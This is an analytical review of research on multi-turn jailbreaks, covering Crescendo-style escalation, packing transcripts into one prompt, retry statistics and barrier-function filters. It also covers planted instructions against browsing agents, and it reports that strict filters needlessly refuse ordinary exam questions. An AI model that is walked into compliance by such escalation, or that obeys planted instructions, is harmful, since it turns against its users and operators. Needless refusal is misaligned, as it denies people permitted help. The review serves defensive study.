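- When they shuffled the order of the earlier passages, the model complied much less, although the content was the same.
- When they cut each passage to 30% or 50% of its length, it also complied less.
- When they kept only the last two passages, it complied less than when they kept only the last one.
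- When they inserted a refusal, it complied less wherever the refusal stood. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the opening passage.

The result for refusals is what the log-odds formula would predict. The other results suggest that adding up a fixed value for each sentence is too crude. That method would give the same total in any order, and if every passage had pushed towards compliance, two passages would have pushed further than one. The formula can accommodate these results because it scores each sentence given the ones before it, but it then can't predict much about a new conversation until somebody has measured those scores. Li and colleagues think that a middle passage acts as noise once the opening that explains it is gone.

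The researchers describe the conversation history as a cause of the model's behaviour, and the test supports this. The test doesn't show whether a controller needs to read the replies, because in every version they fixed the whole text before the model answered. A script that led to the same history should therefore work as well.

In another experiment, on Llama 3 8B and a benchmark of 100 requests, Li and colleagues removed the history, so that each message reached the model as if it were the first. The success rate fell by 25.5 points, the largest drop from removing any single part of the method, and they conclude that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history. But the full method succeeded on 94% of these requests, so without any history it must still have succeeded on about 68%. Without history, the method amounts to a series of separate prompts, which is what the first section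 calls feedback across attempts. Here, that achieved most of what the adaptive conversation did.

Removing the option to retry a turn reduced performance by 19.7 points. This figure mixes two effects, since a controller that can't retry has fewer attempts and more refusals left in the context.

### Gradual or abrupt

Li and colleagues also measured how far Llama 3 8B's internal activations lay along a direction that earlier research had associated with refusal. At the last layer, the value was 2.35 for a direct request. In the conversation, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second, and −0.008 after the third.

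The value falls at every step, and they describe this as a steady drift away from refusal, but about 94% of the fall happens in the first turn, before much history exists. The opening message differed from the direct request in its wording and framing, so most of the change seems to come from that one message, and the later turns mainly keep the model where it ended up. Li and colleagues similarly describe a large jump followed by small steps. Two other published methods produced shorter moves that stayed near the boundary between refusing and complying, and sometimes went back. Li and colleagues drew these paths with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data on a plane, and distances in such plots aren't very reliable. Whether the change is gradual or abrupt therefore depends at least partly on how the conversation opens.

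The two descriptions are also easier to reconcile than they sound, because in the formula of Wolf and colleagues, log-odds can rise steadily while the behaviour changes suddenly. If the log-odds start at −30 and each sentence adds 20, they reach −10 after one sentence, and the ill-behaved source has a weight of 0.005%. After two sentences they reach +10, and its weight is 99.995%. Someone who saw only the replies would notice nothing after the first sentence and a complete change after the second.

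In an appendix, Li and colleagues propose a similar reading of their results, in which safety training acts as a prior, each turn adds evidence, and enough consistent evidence overrides the prior. They add that this doesn't assume language models literally carry out Bayesian inference.

They also consider whether a developer could watch for the drift and step in. An alarm based on a low refusal signal alone would not work, because the signal is also low in harmless technical discussions and creative writing. They suggest combining it with a measure of how strongly the model has taken on a role from the conversation.

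### A barrier around safe conversations

Barrier functions are a standard tool in control engineering for keeping a system out of dangerous states. Adaptive cruise control, for example, has to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If it brakes only when the gap becomes too small, a fast car may be unable to stop in time. The controller therefore needs a set of safe states, combinations of speed and distance from which it can always avoid a collision, and it must act before the car leaves that set. The sign of the barrier function shows whether the current state is in the set.

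Hu, Robey and Liu apply this idea to conversations in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2026). They call a model invariantly safe if there is a set of acceptable replies such that, as long as every reply so far is in the set, the next one will be too, whatever reasonable message the user sends.

The film chatbot shows why it isn't enough for each reply to be safe on its own. Suppose a whodunit has five suspects, and over several turns the chatbot has correctly told a user that four of them are innocent. Each reply looks acceptable because none names the murderer, but the user now needs at most one more question to identify them. A barrier should intervene earlier, around the second or third suspect, because a filter that checks each reply for the murderer's name would act too late.

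If the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues hold, a chat model that accepts any message has no such safe set, because a long enough message can always bring out the unwanted behaviour. Hu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and restrict the messages. In the notation of reachable sets, they shrink U by an amount that depends on the state of the conversation.

Their method starts with a network that turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. A second network, f, updates a hidden state x from the previous state and the embedding u of the user's new message,

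xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), with x₀ = 0.

A third, the safety predictor h(x, u), estimates how the model's reply would score with a judge. It gives the probability of an unsafe score minus the probability of the likeliest safe score, so a negative value means that a safe reply is more likely. The barrier function is its worst case over all the messages the user might send next,

φₖ(x) = maxᵤ h(x, u) + η,

and the safe set contains the states where φₖ(x) is below zero. The threshold η is a safety margin, and raising it makes the safe set smaller.

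According to their theorem, the model is invariantly safe if two conditions hold at every turn. The first is that no message the user could send now can draw an unsafe reply. The second is that no message can move the conversation to a state where the next message could draw one. The conversation in the film example fails the second condition before the first.

Hu and colleagues trained the networks on about 5,300 conversations that four automated attack methods had held with GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 2,250 of them successful attacks. GPT-4o had scored every turn. The networks learn to predict the replies and their scores, with a penalty when the predictor's value gets too close to zero on a turn with a safe reply. A further penalty applies the same test one turn ahead, which trains the network for the second condition. This penalty skips the last three turns of each conversation, on the assumption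 that a successful attack is by then past the point where every next message is safe.

Looking ahead seems to help the defense. ActorAttack, one of the attack methods, succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 38.5% of goals when Hu and colleagues removed the look-ahead penalty, compared with 13.5% when they used all the penalties.

In use, the filter computes h only for the message that has arrived, rather than searching through all possible messages. It blocks the message if h + η is zero or more. The defender therefore also runs a closed loop, in which the same question may pass early in a conversation but be blocked later.

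### What the barrier costs

The filter is small, at about 115 million parameters including the embedding network, and developers can put it in front of a model without retraining the model. The table shows its effect on GPT-4o at different thresholds. Crescendo, ActorAttack and Opposite-day are multi-turn methods, and Crescendo works by gradual escalation. MT-Bench rates the quality of replies in ordinary multi-turn conversations, and MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

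| GPT-4o | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of ActorAttack | 60.0% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 3.5% |
| Success rate of Crescendo | 56.5% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 26.0% |
| Success rate of Opposite-day | 72.5% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 32.5% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.35 | 9.23 | 9.19 | 8.77 |
| MMLU (correct answers) | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.1% | 62.7% |

At η = 0 the filter has little downside, but it hardly reduces Crescendo's success. At η = 0.001 it more than halves the success of all three methods, but it also lowers the exam score by 24 points.

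Hu and colleagues measured needless refusals mainly with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look risky. At the strict threshold, refusals rose slightly, from 0.4% to 2.6% for GPT-4o and from 5.2% to 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a different set of harmless requests, closer to dangerous subjects, refusals by Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 18% to 27%.

The exam score suggests a much larger drawback. Hu and colleagues marked an answer as wrong whenever the filter blocked the question. The score fell by 24.35 points from 87.04, which means the filter blocked 28% of the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. These were ordinary exam questions, so blocking them is a clear case of needless refusal, though the paper counts the drop under helpfulness. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the filter not having been trained on general-knowledge questions that arrive without context.

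Training a model to refuse more has drawbacks too. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to refuse the requests in the attack data raised its needless refusals on XSTest from 7.8% to 21.7%, compared with 9.6% for the strict filter. The success rate of Opposite-day also rose slightly after fine-tuning, from 40.5% to 44%, while the strict filter reduced it to 15%. On harmless requests closer to dangerous subjects, though, fine-tuning left refusals at 34%, while the filter raised them to 40%.

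### What the guarantee covers

The theorem covers the target model only as represented by the networks f and h. Its proof treats a reply as safe whenever the predictor's likeliest score is a safe one, which is valid only if the predictor is right. The remaining success rates show how often it is wrong. Crescendo still succeeded on 26% of goals against GPT-4o behind the strict filter, whereas every attack would fail if the guarantee applied to GPT-4o itself.

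Another gap is that the theorem requires safety against every reasonable next message, and nobody can list them all. Hu and colleagues assume that the messages in their training conversations, which came from attack methods, were the worst possible ones at each turn. The filter generalised to some extent, since it still reduced the success rate of ActorAttack and Opposite-day against Llama 3 8B from about 41% to 15–18% when those attacks were left out of the training data. But Hu and colleagues warn that attackers may develop strategies aimed at the barrier itself, and such messages could be worse than any in the training data.

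The filter's margins are also small. In one conversation that they present in detail, the predictor's value is −0.56 at the first turn, about −0.001 at the third and fourth, −0.22 at the fifth, and +0.0002 at the sixth, where it crosses zero. Having so many values this close to zero could explain why changing η from 0.0001 to 0.001 made such a difference to both the attacks and the exam.

The last problem is that the filter's state ignores the model's replies once training is over. The equation for xₖ takes only the previous state and the user's message as inputs, so two users who send the same three messages have the same state, even if the model refused one of them and gave way to the other. Hu and colleagues assume that replies to the same messages have much the same embeddings on every run, which may be roughly true for a model that behaves consistently. But the log-odds formula and Li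 and colleagues' experiments with inserted refusals imply that the two conversations would be in quite different states. *One Turn Too Late*, another defence from ICML 2026, does take replies into account. Before the user sees a candidate reply, it checks whether that reply, added to everything the user has already received, would be enough to enable harm.

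## Whether one prompt can carry a whole conversation

The simplest way to get a conversation's last reply from a single prompt is to copy the whole transcript into the message. The argument that this should work has four steps:

1. Somebody has had a conversation that ended in the wanted output.
2. The text of that conversation fits into one message.
3. The model responds to its earlier replies in the same way when they arrive inside a user's message.
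4. The packed message therefore leads to the same final reply.

For a story that took three drafts, the message would contain the original request, the first draft, the user's complaint, the second draft and the second complaint, all marked as the user's text. The model would then write the third draft.

### Copying a transcript

If a model is deterministic, resending the user's messages is enough to reproduce a conversation. If its replies are random, pasting in the transcript does more, because it also fixes the model's earlier replies. In the quiz with randomly drawn questions, a player who resends the four messages from an old game wins once in 1,000 runs. A player who pastes in the old game up to the third answer also supplies the questions, so they match the answers. This player would win every time if the host accepted the pasted game as real.

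The last reply is still random, however. If a conversation succeeded only because that reply was lucky, the copy will usually fail, as the original would on most runs.

A transcript copied into one prompt is rarely too long, since the model has already processed all of it as context. But some models write reasoning before each reply that the service doesn't show, and if that reasoning stays in the context, the user's copy will be incomplete.

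### Five conversations with Llama 3 8B

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) is the most direct test of packing. It studied Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually over a conversation, on the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model and on a version with extra training called circuit breakers. This training pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text far from their usual place, so that a harmful reply breaks down as the model writes it. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo conversations still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary one.

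The automated judges' verdicts didn't always match the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers held five conversations by hand and checked each against that definition. All five succeeded on both models.

To see how the models represented these conversations, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers whose input is the 4,096 numbers a model computes for each token. They used replies from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges as training data. On held-out tokens, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless replies with an accuracy of 0.997 for the ordinary model and 0.999 for the hardened one. They describe splitting the data by token, so tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and held-out data, which would make the probes look somewhat more accurate than they are on fresh text.

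They then kept the final reply of each conversation word for word and varied only how much of the conversation came before it. With just the last exchange in the context, the probes usually classed a relatively large share of the reply's tokens as harmful. Adding the previous exchange sharply reduced that share in four of the five conversations, and adding more history tended to reduce it further. With the full conversation, the reply lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones.

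The comparison that matters for packing used the same final reply after four different histories:

| What came before the final reply | Share of the reply's tokens classed as harmful |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | Low |
| The same history, sent as one user message | Nearly identical |
| The full conversation, with the model's earlier replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
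| One direct request | Consistently much higher |

The single-message version also generally worked when the models wrote their own final reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that these models do not give their own messages more weight than user text with the same content. This is good evidence for step 3, but it comes from five conversations, one attack method and two closely related small models. The researchers also warn that the probes may respond to some difference other than harmfulness between the training examples and the conversations.

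They don't consider packing a practical shortcut, because the attacker has to supply the model's side of the conversation. An attacker without a transcript must write those replies, including much of the material the model was supposed to provide. If the attacker has a transcript, they have already obtained the output once, so the packed message is useful mainly for getting that output again or for trying the message on a different model.

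### How much of the model's side is necessary

The mixed result with masked replies suggests that some conversations work mainly through the user's messages, and a study of ordinary chats found something similar. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the next message in real conversations from public logs, with either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 then compared the answers. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, the answers were often as good as those with the full history, or better. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. In 36.4% of cases, the user's message needed no history.

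The models also relied too heavily on their earlier replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later told the model to switch to another. With its earlier code in the context, the model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug. Without that code, it got the answer right. Leaving out the model's replies can therefore improve or worsen the result.

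### Sending only the user's messages

Ha, Kim and colleagues left out the model's replies in *One-Shot is Enough* (2025). They took 537 conversations in which human red-teamers had got a model to misbehave, and combined the user's messages from each into a single prompt, in three layouts. The average length fell from 2,732 tokens, including the model's replies, to 1,096. The target model then answered all the messages in one long reply.

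When one prompt lists several requests to be answered in order, the model answers the earlier ones before it reaches the last, so those answers are in its context. Unlike in a pasted transcript, the model writes this history itself, as it does in a conversation. But the user has to send the last request before seeing any of the answers.

GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as success. The multi-turn figures in this table come from the recorded conversations, with nobody adapting the messages to the model under test.

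| Target model | Recorded conversation | One prompt, by layout | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

The headline gain of up to 17.5 points over the conversations comes from the last column for GPT-4o, where the single prompt gets three attempts at each goal and the conversation gets one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best layout gives an upper bound.

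Across four models and three layouts, with one attempt each, a single prompt had a higher success rate than the conversation in six of the twelve cases and a lower rate in the other six. It did worse in every layout for Llama 3 70B and better in every layout for Mistral 7B. Counting only replies with the maximum score of 1, its rate was lower in ten of the twelve cases. For GPT-4o mini, that rate was 31.7% for the conversation and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the single prompt. So one prompt often drew out something harmful about as reliably as the conversation did, but it usually got the most harmful answers less often.

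The judge also scored different amounts of text in the two conditions. It scored only the last reply of a conversation, but a single prompt produces one reply that answers every message. The extra text could have raised or lowered the scores.

Some tactics became less effective in a single prompt, such as asking the model to continue from its own refusal. This makes sense, since the prompt contains no refusal to continue from. Others, such as surrounding the request with irrelevant instructions, became more effective. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, let through 66.1% of the recorded conversations but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on the layout. Combining the messages seems to have made the harmful intent easier for the filter to detect.

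### Two studies from 2024

Two earlier studies compared the same content in one message and in several. *Jigsaw Puzzles* by Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested a method that splits a request across several messages, none of which looks objectionable alone, and has the model put the pieces together at the end. The researchers tried 189 requests on five models, with five attempts each, in three versions. The first put all the pieces into a single message, the second wrote out the conversation in a single message, including typical replies from the models in earlier tests, and the third was a real conversation. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

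| Target model | All in one message | Conversation written out in one message | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 17.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 89.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.9% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, the three versions were practically equivalent. GPT-4o mini responded similarly to a written-out conversation and a real one, but GPT-4o's results differed by 49 points, the clearest counterexample to step 4 among these studies. Adaptation can't explain this difference, because the user's messages were fixed in advance in all three versions. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the safeguards, which are more likely to react when all the pieces arrive together. With a commercial model, an outside observer can't tell whether the model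 itself or a filter around it reacted.

Ha and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, in a version from November 2024, and two of their three layouts did better than the conversation. But the attack in *Jigsaw Puzzles* depends on no message containing the whole request, and packing puts the whole request in one message. Many of the human conversations presumably worked in other ways, so how well a conversation works after packing depends on the method as well as the model.

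Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, disguised requests by substituting words, then sent the same text either in one message or split across several. They labelled the replies of eight models by hand. On average, 21.0% of the attacks succeeded in one message and 24.1% succeeded when split. The averages were close, but often an attack worked in only one of the two formats. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only in one message. Of those that worked on GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only in one message and none only when split.

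These percentages are less conclusive than they look. The figures for Claude 3 Opus would fit counts as low as five attacks against one, out of twelve. Gibbs and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, and they note that chance could account for some of the mismatch. If every attack had a 50% chance of working in either format, about two-thirds of those that worked at all would work in only one. Running each attack twice in each format would have shown how often the result changes between identical runs.

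GPT-3.5 understood only 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the divided ones. Among attacks that the models understood, 28.7% of the single messages and 36.1% of the divided ones succeeded. Splitting an attack across a conversation may therefore help the attacker by hiding the intent but hurt by making the task harder to follow, and the balance would shift as models improve.

### How newer models treat their own turns

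The two Llama models were almost insensitive to the markers that show who wrote what. Research from 2026 suggests that this sensitivity varies a great deal between models.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Li and colleagues of the previous section) reports tests on 25 models with downloadable weights. The researchers put the same neutral text into a message from the assistant, the user or the system (the operator's instructions), and changed nothing else. In 13 models, the internal representations of the assistant's version were distinct from those of the other two. In the other 12, the assistant's version differed from the user's no more than the user's differed from the system's, which is roughly what step 3 requires.

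Only seven of the 13 models could also use the distinction to say who had written a message. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for text elsewhere. Two earlier models with the same architecture, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, lacked the internal distinction, so it must come from training. The result also depends partly on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's software adds an empty reasoning section to the model's past messages, and when the researchers left this out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning switched on, the model still answered "you" for 63% of its own messages.

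Whether a message appears in the model's turn or the user's can change what the model does as well as what it reports. In a number-guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the message was in its own turn, and guess if it was in the user's. Five of the seven tested combinations of model and reasoning mode behaved this way. If a game in which the model chose the number were copied into one user message, the user would appear to have chosen it, and the model would be expected to guess.

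Models also often fail to fix errors in their own output that they fix when the same errors come from outside, according to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models. A model might therefore read a pasted draft more critically than the same draft in its own turn. That could help someone revising a story, but the single prompt would still not be equivalent to the conversation.

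The words in a transcript matter as well as the turn markers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how confidently Llama 3.1 70B predicted each next token as it read answers to 20 prompts, some written by Llama itself and some by four other models. Its predictions were most confident when it read its own text in the assistant's turn, and the text and the position each contributed separately. Packing a conversation into one prompt keeps the model's text but takes it out of the assistant's turn. The added confidence on a model's own text was almost absent at 2 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion. If sensitivity to the markers grows with size in the same way, results from two 8-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to larger ones.

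Other evidence favours packing a conversation into one prompt. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical web text inside different role markers, then applied them to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the conversation was correctly formatted, and 83% when it had no markers. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as the user's, the probability was again 85%, compared with 2% for user text. On this account, a model identifies who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds.

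This model, gpt-oss-20b, is also one of the seven that recognised their own turns in the test by Li and colleagues. The two results are compatible. The neutral text in that test gave no clue to its author, so only the markers could make a difference. In the gardening conversation, the style and the markers conflicted, and the model followed the style. A pasted transcript resembles the gardening case because it contains the model's characteristic phrasing under the user's marker.

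Style doesn't outweigh content in every model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) planted misleading clues and asked models whether a given passage had come from a tool, such as a web search. Misleading formatting fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The test didn't cover the models' own replies, but it suggests that a plain copy of a conversation would affect the two models differently.

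Someone without a real transcript has a further difficulty, since invented replies may not sound like the model or agree with it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted such replies into the model's own turn. They asked about harmless preferences, such as independent games or blockbusters, kept the questions that a model answered consistently, and then added an earlier reply that took the other side. In 28% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 both moved away from the inserted preference in its final answer and, when asked later, accepted the inserted text as its own. Marking text correctly as the model's turn therefore does not guarantee that the model will stick to the position stated there.

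### What a packed prompt proves

If a packed prompt works on a given model, its output is in R(x₀, U, 1), the set reachable with a single message, provided that U allows messages of that length. Repeated runs show how likely that output is. For the two Llama models, the behaviour that Crescendo brought out could therefore also be reached with a single prompt.

It is much weaker evidence of how anyone would find such a message. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed each automated attack up to ten turns and ten retries, and a little under half of these attacks failed against the hardened model. Copying a successful transcript takes one call, but finding it may have taken dozens. The human conversations behind *One-Shot is Enough* likewise took dozens of professional red-teaming sessions. A success rate for packed prompts that leaves out this search effort can't be compared with the rate of a method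 that starts from nothing.

A packed prompt that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. GPT-4o's low rate in *Jigsaw Puzzles* is evidence against two particular ways of putting the conversation into one message, but a different message might still work. Under the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues, some single message must work.

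## Whether adapting beats a prepared script

A packed prompt that works doesn't show how much of the original conversation's success came from the attacker reading the replies. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that escalate gradually towards a request the model would refuse if asked outright. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced the best-known of these, Crescendo.

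Russinovich and colleagues' automated version uses GPT-4 as the controller, which reads each reply and a judge's score before writing the next message. If the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused exchange from the target's context and tries a new wording, up to ten times. They ran the tool ten times on each of 50 tasks against the GPT-4 of the time. It succeeded in 56% of the runs, and at least once on 98% of the tasks. A rival method, Contextual Interaction Attack, which writes all its messages beforehand, succeeded in 36% of the runs and at least once on 82% of the tasks. On Gemini Pro the gap was wider, at 83% of runs against 42%.

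Adapting seems to do better here, but the adaptive method also had more chances to succeed. A Crescendo run lasted up to ten rounds, plus any deleted refusals, and counted as a success if the judge accepted any of its replies.

In another experiment in the same paper, Russinovich and colleagues took a script of three fixed messages that led Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured how likely the model was to comply when they left messages out. It complied with the last request 99.9% of the time after both earlier messages, but only 17.3% of the time without the first. The last message used "it" to refer to the swear word in the model's own answer. When they named the word instead, compliance fell below 1%. A writer can prepare a message that refers back in this way in advance, because it fits whatever the model has just written.

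The order of messages in a script also matters. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) reports one test in which shuffling the eleven preset messages sent before the final request lowered the success rate.

### The case for conversation

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) did the most to draw attention to conversational attacks. Experienced red-teamers used a chat window to pursue 240 goals against versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defences. Up to three testers tried each goal, with 30 minutes each. On the three defences that also faced automated attacks, the testers succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of the goals. At least one of six automated single-prompt attacks succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%. About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn.

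The comparison changes several things at once, since it sets human testers against programs and lets the testers send as many messages as fit into their half hour. Li, Han and colleagues warn against reading it as one-to-one. The 92% also describes how the testers chose to work, since nobody asked them to try the same goals with one message. Li, Han and colleagues suggested testing that as a follow-up, along with condensing the conversations into single prompts. Ha and colleagues later condensed the same 537 conversations.

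In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) varied only the number of turns an attacker could take. The attacker, the language model Grok-3-mini, rewrote requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. If a judge decided the attack had failed, the attacker read the target's reply and wrote a follow-up in the same conversation. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 35% of the requests with one turn and 86% with up to five. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt, and add that long exchanges seem to weaken the target's defences.

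*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) found a similar rise with the number of turns for another method and offered both explanations: target models may be less safe in longer conversations, and the attacker gets more opportunities to press on or change its approach. The rise alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In *MultiBreak*, a larger study from May 2026, Song, Liu and colleagues published 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals, and compared them with single prompts for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations did up to 44.8 points better.

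But Song and colleagues wrote every message in advance, so any gain from their conversations came without feedback. The size of the gain is also doubtful. The single prompts came from a different generator, and the researchers kept only conversations that had already succeeded against a set of models. Selecting the five categories with the lowest single-prompt scores also favours the conversations, because some of those scores will be low by chance.

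### Counting the tries

In AutoAdv, the attacker gets another try after every failure and stops at the first success. Suppose its five turns were simply five independent tries, each with the 35% chance of the single prompt. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%,

slightly more than the 86% that Reddy and colleagues measured. Extra tries alone could therefore explain the whole gap, with no contribution from the longer context or from reading the replies.

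This calculation overstates the benefit of retrying because it gives every request the same 35% chance, when some requests are much harder than others. In the extreme case, the model always complies with 35% of the requests and never with the rest, so five tries succeed on 35%, the same as one try. For any real set of requests, the success rate after five tries is between 35% and 88%.

In Song and colleagues' tests, retries raised the success rate less than they would have if every conversation had the same chance of succeeding. They sent the human testers' conversations, as fixed scripts, to a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. One try succeeded for 29.3% of the conversations, five tries for 52.7% and ten tries for 60.8%. Equal chances would have given 82% for five tries and 97% for ten. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model in AutoAdv's comparison, the rate rose from 48.8% with one try to 71.9%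 with five, where equal chances would have given 96%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a way to model this. Each request gets its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and the smaller the sum α + β, the more requests lie close to "never" or "always". The expected share of requests that succeed within N tries is then

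1 − [β/(α + β)] · [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] · … · [(β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)].

For the scripts sent to the DeepSeek model, a beta distribution with α + β = 1 and a mean of 29.3% gives success rates of 52.5% after five tries and 60.8% after ten, almost exactly what Song and colleagues measured. With the same spread, AutoAdv's 35% would rise to about 60% in five tries. That would leave about 26 points to attribute to the longer context and the feedback.

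The 60% figure is probably too low, though, because Song and colleagues sent the same text each time. An attacker who writes a new prompt for each try may find a wording that works where the last one didn't. The figure for five fresh prompts is therefore likely to be between 60% and 88%, and nothing in AutoAdv narrows that range.

A fairly simple control would separate the effects of conversation and feedback from the effect of repeated attempts. The same attacker would write five single prompts for each request and send each to a fresh chat. In one version, it would write all five without seeing any replies. In another, it would learn from the failed attempts, as *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (2024) had already done. If the five blind prompts came close to 86%, neither the conversation nor the feedback would have added much.

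The retry sum also gives an upper limit on what resending the same text can achieve, because unequal difficulty can only lower the result. A success rate well above that limit needs another explanation. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) provides an example. It tested AI agents that browse the web and meet pages with planted instructions, which try to make the agent do something its user never asked for. On 1,024 tasks, the original planted texts worked 0.5% to 4% of the time, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%.

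For GPT-5.5, the original texts worked on 0.49% of tasks. Sending the same texts 64 times would succeed on at most 27%, but the revised texts reached 65%. The starting rate rests on only five tasks, but doubling it would raise the maximum only to 47%. For Kimi K2, the maximum is about 32% and the revised texts reached 95%. Changing the text clearly helped against these two agents. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the maximum is already 85%, so the 93% result is much weaker evidence. The figures don't show whether the attacker needed to see how the agent had reacted, or whether 64 different texts written without that feedback would have done as well.

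### The same budget and the same judges

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison. It rebuilt five published multi-turn methods from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3.

One of the parts is the prompt generator, which Zhang and colleagues classify as offline or online. An offline method plans its messages before the conversation starts, while an online method writes each message after the previous reply. Crescendo and X-Teaming are online, and X-Teaming also starts from a pool of different plans. Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker (which other papers call ActorAttack) are offline. None of these three is purely scripted, because each rewrites a planned message if the target refuses it or the conversation goes badly.

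In the published versions, each method had its own allowance of calls and its own judge. Zhang and colleagues first let every method work as its inventors intended, with up to 50 interactions with the target model per request. They then allowed at most ten, with no more than three retries at any turn and no starting over. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges all agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

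| Method | Messages written | Own settings | At most 10 interactions | Three judges agree | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | After each reply | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Crescendo | After each reply | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | Beforehand | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | Beforehand | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | Beforehand | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

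When each method ran under its own settings, Crescendo was the weakest of the five and Chain of Attack the strongest. Applying both limits reversed the ranking, and the two methods that adapt their messages outperformed the three that plan them in advance.

The smaller budget hurt the methods that rely on starting again. Across the four models, ActorBreaker lost 20 to 36 points, X-Teaming 16 to 31 and Chain of Attack 12 to 35, while Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door never changed by more than eight. Requiring all three judges to agree had an even bigger effect on two of the methods. Foot-In-The-Door lost 59 to 69 points and Chain of Attack 42 to 60, because much of their apparent strength had come from lenient judges. The other three methods lost between 5 and 23 points.

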